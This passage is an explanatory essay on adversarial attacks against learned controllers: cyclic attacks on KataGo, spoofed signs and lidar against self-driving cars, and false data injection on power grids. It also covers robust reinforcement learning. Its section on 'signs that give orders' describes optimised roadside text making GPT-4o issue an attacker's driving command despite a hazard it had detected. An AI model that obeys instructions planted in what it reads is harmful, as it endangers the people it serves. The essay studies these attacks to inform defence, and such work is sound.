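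In the resulting cyclic attack, the attacker leads KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

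The attacker played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs. It beat a superhuman program only by exploiting a specific weakness, which other superhuman programs also had. Human experts learned the method and beat several of those programs without computer help.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. One was to add known cyclic positions to KataGo's training, which its developer had begun doing in December 2022. A network trained this way never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further against the defended network, the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, with only a slight change in strategy. This further training used 8% as much computing power as the defence. Another attacker found a new strategy that gets KataGo to give away two stones, after which a rule against repeating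 positions stops it from recapturing.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternately training the network against the latest attacker and the attacker against the improved network. The network learned to beat each attacker it had trained against, losing only a few percent of games. But the last attacker won as many as 90% of games against the final network, using 26% as much computing power. A separately trained attacker won 81%, using less than 5% as much.

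The third defence changed the network's architecture. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its assessment from small patches of the board, and this might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached a professional level, but a retrained attacker still won 78% of games. This attack took a relatively large amount of computing power, more than four times as much as the transformer program when the attacker's earlier training is included.

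The win rates depend heavily on how many positions the victim examines per move:

| Victim | Attacker | 512 positions | 4,096 positions | 65,536 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 2022 | Original cyclic attacker | – | 97% | – |
| Trained on known positions, December 2023 | Attacker with the two-stone trick | 91% | – | – |
| Trained on known positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attacker | – | 65% | 27% |
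| Trained on known positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attacker | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 81% | 4% | – |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic attacker | – | – | 78% |

The defences did help, because most of these rates are well below 97%, and one attacker almost stopped winning when the victim searched more deeply. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

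But the nine rounds also made the network worse at ordinary Go. The undefended network it started from beat it in 66% of games at 4,096 positions per move. All the attackers in the series used variations of the same ring. An amateur can avoid them all by capturing the small group inside the ring first, but the network learned to beat one variation and then lost to the next.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a more encouraging result by mixing convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the cyclic attack, the mixed network reduced the attack's success from 70.44% to 23.91%. But those games were fixed in advance, so the attacker could not adapt. KataGo's first defence did even better against an attacker that didn't adapt, but failed once Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker.

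The Go experiments are the best evidence so far that high average skill alone doesn't make a system robust. KataGo could beat any human in a normal game and still lose almost every game to a program that amateurs can beat.

### From the Go board to roads and grids

Go is easy to defend in several respects, because the rules are exact, the attacker has a limited number of legal moves, and nobody can falsify the board position that KataGo receives. KataGo also trained against an opponent that always played to win, whereas few people in ordinary traffic are trying to cause a crash.

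Cars and grids are not necessarily easier to deceive than a Go program, because they can have protections that it lacks. Readings on a grid have to agree with each other. For example, the power flowing into a substation must match the power flowing out plus whatever local customers use. Someone who falsifies one meter therefore has to falsify others to hide the contradiction. A car can similarly compare its camera with its lidar.

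The robot with the hidden trigger shows that a second sensor can protect against some attacks but not all. Three older kinds of trigger worked in only 21% to 57% of trials on it, which Huang and colleagues attribute partly to the lidar readings that the adversary couldn't control. But their own trigger worked in 83.5% of trials without altering the lidar readings. The robot's network combined the two kinds of data rather than checking one against the other.

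An adversary in the physical world also has fewer chances to practise safely. The original cyclic attacker trained for more than 500 million steps and could lose any number of games without consequence. Somebody who practises on a public road risks a crash or an arrest, and the company can study the recordings and change the software. The adversary can reduce this risk by practising elsewhere, since an attack developed against one system often works on others. The cyclic attack and the line-cutting attacks on grid agents both worked on programs they had never trained against.

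Extra search weakened most of the attacks on Go programs, so a controller with time to look ahead may be harder to exploit. A grid controller that relieves congestion has minutes for each decision, but a car that has to brake has far less time. Physical systems can also leave a margin for error. In one of Fan and colleagues' simulated driving tasks, controllers that drove more slowly broke no safety limits under the two weaker attacks, though they earned a somewhat lower reward.

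Some weaknesses in a self-driving car's policy are not worth removing. Gleave and colleagues point out that even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a cooperative activity such as driving. A car that always stops for pedestrians lets anyone hold it up by standing in front of it, but a car that couldn't be exploited this way would be far more dangerous. Unlike the developers of a Go program, which only has to avoid losing, a car's developers therefore have to decide which kinds of exploitation to prevent.

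The acceptable failure rate is also much lower for a car than for a board game. After nine rounds of training, the Go network still lost a few percent of games to attackers it had already practised against. That is a good defence in a board game, but a car that crashed in a few percent of encounters with a known trick would be unfit for the road.

Adding a safeguard gives the attacker a new target. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a simulated contest in which AI coding agents attacked and defended a humanoid robot's software over eight rounds. In the fifth and sixth rounds, the attackers shifted towards targeting the new defence. The contest was run only once, so little can be concluded from the timing of this shift. Still, a developer who adds a sensor check should test attacks on the check as well as on the controller.

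## Is deliberate deception a realistic threat to vehicles and grids in service?

Most attackers in the laboratory experiments could change a controller's readings directly or practise against it millions of times. Someone on a public street can usually do neither, and has to alter something the car's sensors will pick up, such as a road sign.

### Altered signs and road markings

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The researchers altered speed-limit signs in ways a person would find hard to notice, and the signs consistently misled a commercial car's system in real driving. The researchers did not need to know how the system worked internally.

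In the same year, Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported that a few small stickers on the road had made a Tesla running Autopilot steer towards the oncoming lane. Tesla answered that a driver can override Autopilot at any time. That is a fair answer if the driver is attentive, but it doesn't apply to a robotaxi, which has no driver.

A single success doesn't show how often such attacks would work. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) gives a much better idea, because it tested published attacks on four commercial cars. All the attacks were meant to hide a sign from the car. They failed in 28 of the 30 combinations tested, and their success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the papers that introduced them. Two out of 30 is also 6.67%, so the two combinations that worked apparently did so every time.

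The researchers suggest that sign memory may be one reason for the failures. A car with this feature keeps a detected sign on record even if the camera then loses sight of it, so an attack has to hide the sign in every frame of the approach. If frames were independent, an attack that hides the sign in 95% of them would hide it throughout a 50-frame approach only about 8% of the time. Errors in neighbouring frames tend to go together, so the real figure would be higher. Memory could help an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one brief mistake might be enough.

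But the study's results give this explanation little support. The attacks fooled only one car, which had sign memory, and never fooled the car without it. Some other difference between commercial systems and research models probably matters too.

Success rates from research models are a poor guide to attacks on cars on sale today, and are probably far too high. But the study tested existing attacks, and an attacker could buy the same model of car and practise on it. The Go experiments showed how much less effective a defence can become once the attacker adapts to it. However, sign recognition is only one part of a car's perception, and misreading a sign doesn't necessarily cause a crash.

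### False lidar returns

Because lidar relies on reflected laser light, an attacker with another laser can make it miss a real object or register a false one. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier demonstrations took place in controlled settings, leaving doubts about whether the attacks would work at real driving speeds and distances. They built equipment that tracks a moving vehicle and keeps the laser aimed at its sensor. They also designed an attack meant to hide objects even from newer lidars, which mark their own pulses to distinguish them from other light.

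The object-hiding attack succeeded at least 96% of the time against a vehicle driving at 60 km/h. The researchers also tried it at night on a private road against a research vehicle running self-driving software, which they kept to 5 km/h to avoid damage. The results show that an attacker can hide an object from a moving car's lidar at ordinary city speeds, but they don't show that somebody could hide a lorry from a commercial robotaxi in traffic.

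*SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes an attack on a vehicle's estimate of its own position that aims to push it out of its lane. The attacker needs a roadside laser device and must know the route in advance, which is possible with an autonomous bus. The study also assumes that the vehicle locates itself by lidar alone. A vehicle that compares lidar with other sensors would be harder to mislead, provided its software acts when they disagree.

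### Signs that give orders

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in words. Their developers hope that the models' general knowledge will help in situations missing from the driving data. Because these models can read road signs, an attacker could try to influence them by putting up a sign with misleading text.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, searched automatically for signs that would make a model give a chosen driving command. They tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and InternVL, an openly available model. One test used street images that had played no part in designing the signs. In another, the model directed a small robot vehicle with a second robot standing in its way, so the correct command was to stop. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's chosen command:

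| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street images | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot, sign beside the route | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

In one of the robot tests, GPT-4o generated a warning that the vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, then an instruction to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe. The model had detected the hazard, as had the Waymo car that slowed down for floodwater and drove in anyway.

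InternVL's results look less alarming when compared with its behavior when no sign was present. On the street images, it gave the attacker's command a third of the time without a sign, so the attack added only 18 percentage points. In the robot tests, it ordered the vehicle forward into the obstacle about one time in six without a sign. Accidents are therefore a more immediate concern than attacks for anyone considering using InternVL to control a vehicle.

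Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its greater ability to read text. If they are right, a more capable model won't automatically be safer. Newer models may also be better at judging which text to obey, but these tests can't show that.

The attacker in this study never touches the vehicle or its software, but must practise on the same model and know the task and the instructions the developers gave it. A casual sign often failed, and searching for better wording and appearance made a large difference.

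Ignoring all written text would stop these attacks, but it would also stop a car from obeying a road worker who holds up a sign. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) uses edited street scenes to illustrate this difficulty. In one, a user told the model to drive ahead, but it turned right when a roadside advertisement read "TURN RIGHT". In another, it drove past a "Road Closed" sign. The model gave the sign too much weight in the first scene and too little in the second. A safeguard the researchers added correctly dismissed the advertisement, but two chosen scenes can't establish how reliable it is.

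Neither study tested a commercial car. The question is relevant to Waymo's cars because Waymo trained part of its network using Gemini. However, a misleading sign would also have to get past the separate software that checks each path.

### What people actually do to robotaxis

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a Waymo or Cruise car by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. They were protesting against the spread of robotaxis. Fortune (2023) reports fire service complaints that the cars had already blocked fire engines and caught hoses in their axles.

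The cone barely counts as deception, because there was an object on the bonnet and stopping was a reasonable response. The activists exploited the car's cautious behaviour.

Two years later, a software engineer named Riley Walz arranged for 50 people to order Waymo cars to the same dead-end street at dusk. According to SFist's *50 Waymos sent to dead end SF street in pranksters DDoS attack* (2025), nobody got in and Waymo charged each person $5, which comes to about $250 in total. The company disabled rides until the next morning, according to Hong's *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same* (2026), but only in the immediate area (Bedigan, 2025).

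Here the target was Waymo's booking service. Each car did what a customer had asked, so better driving software would not have helped. The bookings had a common cause, as did the requests for remote help during San Francisco's power cut.

Other people have blocked Waymo cars or scrawled on them with passengers inside. Waymo, which was then recording about 100,000 rides a week, told KQED that such situations were "exceedingly rare." That may be true per ride, but a passenger in that situation still can't drive away.

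These incidents confirm part of premise 4, the claim that adversaries will look for conditions in which a controller fails. People do look for weaknesses in robotaxis, and they find them without expertise in machine learning. But the protesters and pranksters wanted to stop the cars, so their behaviour is weak evidence that anyone will try to make one crash.

### Attacks on working grids

Attackers of power grids have had more serious aims. On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how the intruders remotely opened circuit breakers, the switches that disconnect parts of a grid. The companies believed the intruders had already obtained genuine login details. The intruders also erased files and damaged communications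 equipment, apparently to slow repairs. This account rests mainly on interviews, because the US team could not independently review the technical evidence. The US government later attributed the attack to the Russian state.

A year later, attackers used a program called Industroyer against a transmission substation outside Kyiv. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* explains that the program misused the substation's legitimate controls. Parts of the city and its region lost power for over an hour. The attackers had probably first entered the company's office network early that year, months before they reached the substation.

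The Polish attacks of 29 December 2025 hit more sites but cut off no customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, lists as targets at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people. At the farms, the attackers got in through accounts that required only a password, then disabled equipment that in many cases still had its default login. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating. At the heat plant, security software blocked a program designed to destroy data.

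Attackers hit a second, smaller heat plant on the same day. They shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system, but staff restored both before any customer lost heat or electricity, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

Accounts differ on how close Poland came to disaster. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister saying the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. CERT Polska found that even losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the national grid at the time. Its assessment is more specific and so more useful here, but it covers only the farms. A heating failure in freezing weather would have been dangerous even without a blackout.

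The attackers' intent is less in doubt. CERT Polska compares the attacks to arson, and The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports that the UK and the EU formally blamed Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026. Some attackers of energy systems therefore have a state's resources and want to cause damage.

None of these attacks is known to have targeted a learned controller. The attackers opened breakers, or disabled conventional industrial controllers, protective relays and network equipment. In the Polish case they may have used AI themselves, as CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote much of the program used to destroy files at the manufacturing company. But learned controllers for transmission grids are still mostly at the research and testing stage, so attackers have had few to target, and their choices so far are little evidence of what they would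 do if such controllers became common.

### False readings that agree with each other

An intruder trying to deceive a grid controller would first have to get past the grid's consistency checks. Suppose the meters at a substation show 100 megawatts (MW) coming in, 60 MW going out and 40 MW going to local customers. If the intruder changes only the first figure, to 80, the readings no longer add up and the check raises an alarm. If the intruder also changes the second figure to 40, the readings balance again.

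Feeding false measurements into a grid's monitoring system is called false data injection. Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 that a suitable combination of false measurements can pass the standard check on a grid's readings, however large the errors are. The check only tests whether the readings fit a possible state of the grid, so it can miss false readings that fit a state the grid isn't in.

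The attack requires a lot of access. The meter at the other end of the line leaving the substation must also show the lower figure, and its reading has to agree with those of meters further along. The intruder therefore needs control of a group of meters and enough knowledge of the grid to work out what each should show.

The check still gives a learned controller some protection. In many laboratory attacks, the adversary can change each reading separately. On a real grid, a large share of those combinations would probably set off an alarm, so laboratory results may exaggerate the danger unless the researchers also required the false readings to agree with each other. Small changes are harder to catch because meters are never perfectly accurate, so the check has to tolerate some disagreement.

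### Would an attacker bother?

An intruder with the access needed for all this could often do harm more directly. In Ukraine, the attackers could open the breakers themselves, so they had no reason to trick anyone else into doing it. Similarly, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down, which would also mislead human drivers and needs no knowledge of neural networks.

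One reply is that an attacker may need access only to a system's public surroundings to deceive it. This has some force for cars, since a printed sign needs no break-in and was enough to mislead a model in Burbano and colleagues' tests. But most of the attacks on commercial cars failed, and the lidar attacks need specialised equipment. An attacker on a public street can also use simple methods, such as the cones. The reply has much less force for grids, where an attacker usually has to break into a private network before changing any readings. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers got in through a network of this kind and then attacked the machinery directly.

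Another reply is that deception may leave no trace. Burbano and colleagues assume, but did not test, that an attacker could remove a misleading sign afterwards. The car's cameras would probably have recorded the sign, since it works only if they capture it. Investigators would still have to realise that the sign mattered, which might take time if the mistake resembled one that such cars already make by accident.

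Ordinary intruders can hide their traces too, so deception has no clear advantage in concealment. Staff at the smaller Polish plant first blamed a contractor for the shutdown, because maintenance was under way. The attackers had wiped or damaged the devices they came through, and CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened. The Record reports that investigators succeeded only because one router ran older software that kept its records through a factory reset.

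The most worrying possibility is that one trick could work on a whole fleet, because the cars share a policy. Cars with the same software do make the same mistakes, as when seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes on the same day. A misleading sign on a busy road might likewise affect every car in a fleet that passed it. No experiment described here has tested this on a commercial fleet, and in the test of four commercial cars the attacks fooled only one. That result is only mildly reassuring, because cars with identical software should be much more alike than cars from different manufacturers. Once the company noticed the trick, it could warn or withdraw the whole fleet, which would limit the damage if the first failures were minor.

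But conventional attacks can spread in the same way. The Polish farms did not share a learned policy, but they had similar equipment and similarly weak logins, and the attackers disabled devices at 30 sites in one day. A shared policy adds another common weakness to those that operators already have.

For today's grids the objection seems largely right, and default passwords deserve attention before adversarial training does. The objection could weaken if a learned controller acted on its own across a large area. The Polish attackers held equipment at 30 farms whose complete loss would not have destabilised the grid. If a central controller relied on readings from those farms, false readings might lead it to switch lines far beyond them, and an intruder with limited access could then do more damage by deception than by sabotage. This is conjecture, and the consistency checks would make such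 an attack harder. But designers still have reason to ask how much a controller's actions can depend on readings from any one group of sites.

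## How does training for the worst case work, and what does it guarantee?

Designers can prepare a controller for disturbances, accidental or deliberate, by training it for the worst case. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, developed the theory of the game against "Nature", and Iyengar published a similar theory the same year. The theory gives a guarantee, but only for problems small enough to list every state. Engineers have adapted the idea to neural networks, but most of these versions lack that guarantee.

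### Solving the game one step at a time

Let $V(s)$ be the highest return that a controller can guarantee on average from state $s$. The robust Bellman equation splits this long-term quantity into single steps:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'} p(s')\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

The controller picks an action $a$. The minimum then selects the worst probabilities $p$ from $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, the set of plausible probabilities for what follows that action in that state. The sum adds the next reward to the discounted value of the next state. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation, the basis of much of reinforcement learning.

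A computer can solve the equation by starting with a guess of zero for every state, calculating the right-hand side, and repeating this with the new values. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The resulting policy takes the maximising action in each state. If the true probabilities lie in the set, the policy's average return from state $s$ is at least $V(s)$.

Taking the minimum adds little computation for suitable sets, and Nilim and El Ghaoui concluded that robustness required practically no extra computing. They also compared a Nature that chooses once with one that can choose again at every step, and proved that in endless problems with discounting, the controller gets the same worst-case return against both.

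### How small errors compound

Suppose a controller earns 1 for every step in which it keeps a system running, and the system survives each step with probability $p$. After a failure it earns nothing more. With no choices to make, the equation becomes $V = 1 + \gamma p V$, so

$$V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma p}$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, a system that never failed would have a value of 100. Lowering the probability of surviving each step from 0.99 to 0.97 halves the value, from about 50 to about 25. The chance of lasting 100 steps falls even more, from 37% to 5%.

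Now suppose the controller also has a cautious mode, which earns only 0.7 per step but has a known survival probability of 0.99. The designers know only that the fast mode's survival probability lies between 0.97 and 0.99. Nature picks 0.97, so the robust equation is

$$V = \max\{\,1 + 0.99 \times 0.97\,V,\ \ 0.7 + 0.99 \times 0.99\,V\,\}$$

The solution is about 35.2, which the controller gets by staying in cautious mode. Running fast for one step and then returning to cautious mode would yield only 34.8 in the worst case.

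An ordinary controller trained at a survival probability of 0.99 would run fast, with an expected return of 50.3. If the true probability is 0.97, its expected return is 25.2, which is 10 less than the robust controller's. If the simulator's 0.99 is correct, the robust controller gives up 15, or 30% of the possible return. The fast mode is better whenever its true survival probability exceeds about 0.981.

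Caution is worthwhile here because the system has many steps left to run. If it had only 23, the fast mode would be the better choice even in the worst case.

### When uncertainties are linked

The robust Bellman equation treats every state and action separately. This works if the uncertainty set is rectangular, which means that Nature's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choice for any other. (Two independent intervals, drawn on two axes, form a rectangle.) According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), some optimal policy then takes one fixed action in each state. A looser form of rectangularity lets Nature link its choices for different actions in the same state, and the best policy may then have to choose actions at random.

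Real uncertainties are often linked between states. Suppose a car takes ten bends, of which at most one is icy, and the chance of a skid is 3% on an icy bend and 1% on a dry one. The chance of at least one skid is then at most 11.4%. A rectangular set can't include the limit of one icy bend, so its worst case has ice on all ten, and the chance of at least one skid rises to 26.3%. A controller trained for that case would drive more slowly than the danger justifies.

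Researchers have proposed uncertainty sets that limit how many states can go wrong, and Grand-Clément discusses one named "Lightning Does not Strike Twice". Such a limit could be dangerous on a power grid. In the Spanish blackout, each disconnection made the next more likely, so a limit that assumes failures are independent would have excluded the cascade. A rectangular set at least allows every state to go wrong together.

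Without rectangularity, the best policy may need memory and may depend on where the system is likely to start. Even calculating the worst case of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on every such problem as it grows. In Grand-Clément's proof, a controller earns a reward in only one state, and Nature tries to delay each return to it. Under the limits in the proof, the longest delay comes from a route that visits every other state exactly once. Finding Nature's best move would therefore also settle whether such a route exists, which is itself an NP-hard problem. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) notes that the worst case remains hard to calculate even when the uncertainty set is convex with flat faces.

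The designers also have to decide how large the set should be. Wiesemann and colleagues, in an earlier paper also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use past observations to build a confidence region, a set that contains the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. The policy's guarantee then holds with the same confidence, provided the observations come from the conditions in which the controller will work.

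Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that the simplest option, a separate interval around each probability, can produce very cautious policies. It lets many estimates be wrong by the maximum amount at once, even when the data make that combination very unlikely. They prefer sets that limit how poorly the probabilities, taken together, can fit the data.

### From tables to neural networks

A computer can't list every state of a grid with more than $10^{21}$ possible arrangements, so a neural network has to estimate the values. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) explains why robust values are harder to estimate than ordinary ones. The controller gathers experience in normal conditions, where the events that matter most in the worst case may be rare or absent. Robust values can also be too complicated for a network that represents ordinary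 values well.

Ghosh and colleagues prove guarantees for a method that learns such values, under several assumptions. One is that Nature can make outcomes that occur in the training environment more likely but can't add new ones. The worst case can therefore include a voltage cascade only if the simulator can produce one.

Even for rectangular sets, *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that a single step of the robust calculation can take too long in practice. Engineers therefore mostly use approximations:

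| Method | Uncertainty set | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player training | Whatever the training adversary may do | Usually none for neural networks | Up to twice as much simulated experience |
| Random variation of the simulator | Chosen ranges of simulator settings | None for the worst setting | Training across many settings, most of them harmless |
| Stability penalty | Readings within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth | A limit on the loss, often too loose to use | A search for the worst reading during training |
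| Certificate | Readings within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth | Proof that an action cannot change, or can change only slightly | Many safe actions may fail to qualify |

### Training against an opponent

In 2017, Pinto and colleagues trained simulated robots against an adversary, a second learned program that pushed them off balance. They alternated between improving the robot's policy and improving the adversary, keeping the other fixed each time. Zhang and colleagues report that the robots performed better as a result and coped better with changes in mass and friction.

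If both sides reached equilibrium, the robot would have the best possible worst-case performance against that adversary. But neural network training may stop far from equilibrium, and the policy can't learn to fix a weakness that the adversary never finds. The defended Go networks beat the attackers they had trained against, then lost to new ones. Pan and colleagues' grid agent also improved against its training attacker, but nobody tested it against a new one.

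*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* applies the same alternation to false readings. The adversary learns which readings do the most damage over the whole run, rather than only at the next step.

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, illustrate why this matters with a valley crossed by two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer and wide. The short route is better in clear weather, but in fog the controller should choose the wide bridge before it reaches either, because steady steering may not be enough on the narrow one. Training that only makes each action less sensitive to errors could fail to teach the controller to make this choice.

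Alternating training takes about twice as much simulated experience, since the controller and the adversary each need their own. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid this. The controller's loss is the adversary's gain, so the adversary's estimate of future reward is the controller's with the sign reversed, and they can calculate harmful readings from the controller's estimates.

### Varying the simulator

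Random variation is simpler because it needs no adversary. For each run, the simulator draws new settings, such as road grip or brake strength, and the controller learns to do well on average across them.

Training to maximise average return can still produce a risky policy. In the survival example, suppose the fast mode's survival probability is 0.99 in half the simulated runs and 0.97 in the other half, and the controller can't tell which half it is in. The fast mode is then worth 37.7 on average and the cautious mode 35.2, so the controller runs fast, even though the fast mode is worth only 25.2 in the worse half. The controller would switch to the cautious mode if enough of the runs were bad, but not if it simply trained for longer on the same mix.

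Varying conditions during training can still make a large practical difference. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, at the University of Tartu, trained controllers on simulated cars whose steering and acceleration were up to 10% stronger or weaker than commanded, a difference the controllers couldn't observe directly. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that without this variation, the controllers made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, because they steered too much or too little.

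Designers can also combine variation with a worst-case objective. They limit how often each setting can occur, then train the policy for the worst frequencies within those limits rather than for one fixed set. Xu and colleagues describe this as a way to get less cautious policies, since it keeps some information about which conditions are likely.

### Keeping actions stable

Zhang and colleagues tried to make policies react less to false readings. During training, their method takes each state the controller visits, searches for the permitted false reading that would change its action most, and adds a penalty for the change:

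$$\text{training loss} + \kappa \sum_{s}\ \max_{\|\hat{s}-s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\, \pi(\cdot\mid \hat{s})\big)$$

$D$ measures the difference between the action chosen from the true state $s$ and the one chosen from the false state $\hat{s}$. The number $\kappa$ sets how much stability counts relative to ordinary reward.

They compared this with a simpler defence, in which an adversary falsified the readings in half of the training steps. Each cell below gives the average reward without an attack, then under the strongest attack tested:

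| Simulated robot | Ordinary training | Attacks during training | Stability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| Two-legged walker | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 6,624 / 6,074 |

The simple defence ruined the controllers' performance even without an attack. The stability penalty helped all three robots under attack, but the hopper still lost 60% of its reward. Nakanishi and colleagues report that stronger attacks later defeated defences of this kind, so the figures under attack are probably too favourable.

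A stable policy isn't necessarily a good one. A driver should react very differently to a pedestrian standing on the kerb and one stepping off it, although the two positions are close together. If they are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, the penalty discourages this difference in reaction.

### What a certificate proves

Unlike an attack, which tests one false reading at a time, a certificate covers every permitted reading. A program calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs across the range of readings. Suppose the score for braking always lies between 5 and 7, and the score for continuing between 2 and 4. Braking would always score higher, so no permitted reading could make the controller continue. If the lower bound for braking were 3, the ranges would overlap and the program could not prove that the controller would always brake.

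Overlapping bounds don't mean an attack exists, because the bounds may be loose. Zhang and colleagues trained one version of a controller for the video game Pong that kept a perfect score of 21 under attack, but the certificate program could not certify any of its actions. An ordinarily trained controller also had no certified actions, and attacks lowered its score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible.

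For controllers with continuous actions, such as a steering angle, a certificate can bound how far false readings move the action. Zhang and colleagues' formula turns this into a bound on the total loss. If false readings can shift the action probabilities by at most 0.1%, the loss at a discount factor of 0.99 is at most about 20 times the largest one-step reward. This bound is useful because the most any policy could earn is 100 times that reward, but it requires an extremely stable policy.

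A certificate also doesn't show that the original action was right. For example, a car could be certified to choose the same action despite small camera errors, even if that action is driving into floodwater.

### Robust voltage control

Adversarial training looks more favourable in recent work on power networks. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained a controller for a simulated local network with 123 buses and 20 solar installations. Every hour, the controller adjusted batteries, transformers and other equipment to keep voltages within 5% of normal. The attacker knew the controller's neural network and could change each voltage reading by up to 10% of the normal voltage.

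They used two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates the most harmful direction once and changes the readings in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this 20 times in smaller steps, correcting its direction each time. The table covers 50 simulated days for each test, and rewards closer to zero are better:

| Training | Reward without attack | Violations under FGSM | Violations under PGD |
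|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −7.11 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| With FGSM attacks | −6.88 | 0 | 257 |
| With PGD attacks | −6.73 | 0 | 0 |

Training against the stronger attack also protected the controller from the weaker one, but not the other way round. The controller trained against the weaker attack had no violations under that attack and 257 under the stronger one, so a developer who tested it only with the attack from its training would have missed them all.

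The reward would also have been a misleading measure of safety, because it counts power losses and equipment use as well as voltage violations. FGSM reduced the ordinary controller's reward more than PGD did (to −23.34, compared with −19.96), although PGD caused far more voltage violations.

Attacks during training worked here but not on Zhang and colleagues' robots, and timing may be part of the reason. Chung and Zhang started the attacks after 1,000 of the 9,000 training episodes and then used them only about half the time, because strong early attacks had made training unstable. Pan and colleagues also trained their grid agent normally before introducing the attacker. But the tasks and learning methods also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison whether timing mattered.

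The zeros in the table apply to two closely related attacks with the same size limit. Unlike the adversary in alternating training, neither attacker learned a plan for the whole day. The ordinary controller was also fairly weak and had 650 violations even when it wasn't attacked. These results are good evidence that adversarial training helps, but they don't show that the network would withstand a new attacker.

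Amiri (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, reports results for both lane keeping and voltage control. The method trains against attacks that respect physical limits and carry over from one step to the next. Amiri claims up to 35% more reward in the worst case and over 80% fewer safety violations than strong alternatives. The 35% figure is the best result rather than the typical one. One method that worked on both cars and grids would be valuable, but the claims deserve little weight until somebody reproduces them, because this is a single-author preprint with no sign of peer review.

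### Robustness from experience alone

A rival view is that a controller with broad enough experience becomes robust without training for the worst case. The strongest support comes from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025). They trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, produced this in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors.

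In self-play, a policy learns in traffic made up of copies of itself. Gigaflow simulated up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians in each world, all controlled by the same network. It varied their size, handling and rewards, so some drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. No agent had access to the others' goals or rewards, so each had to cope with unpredictable behaviour.

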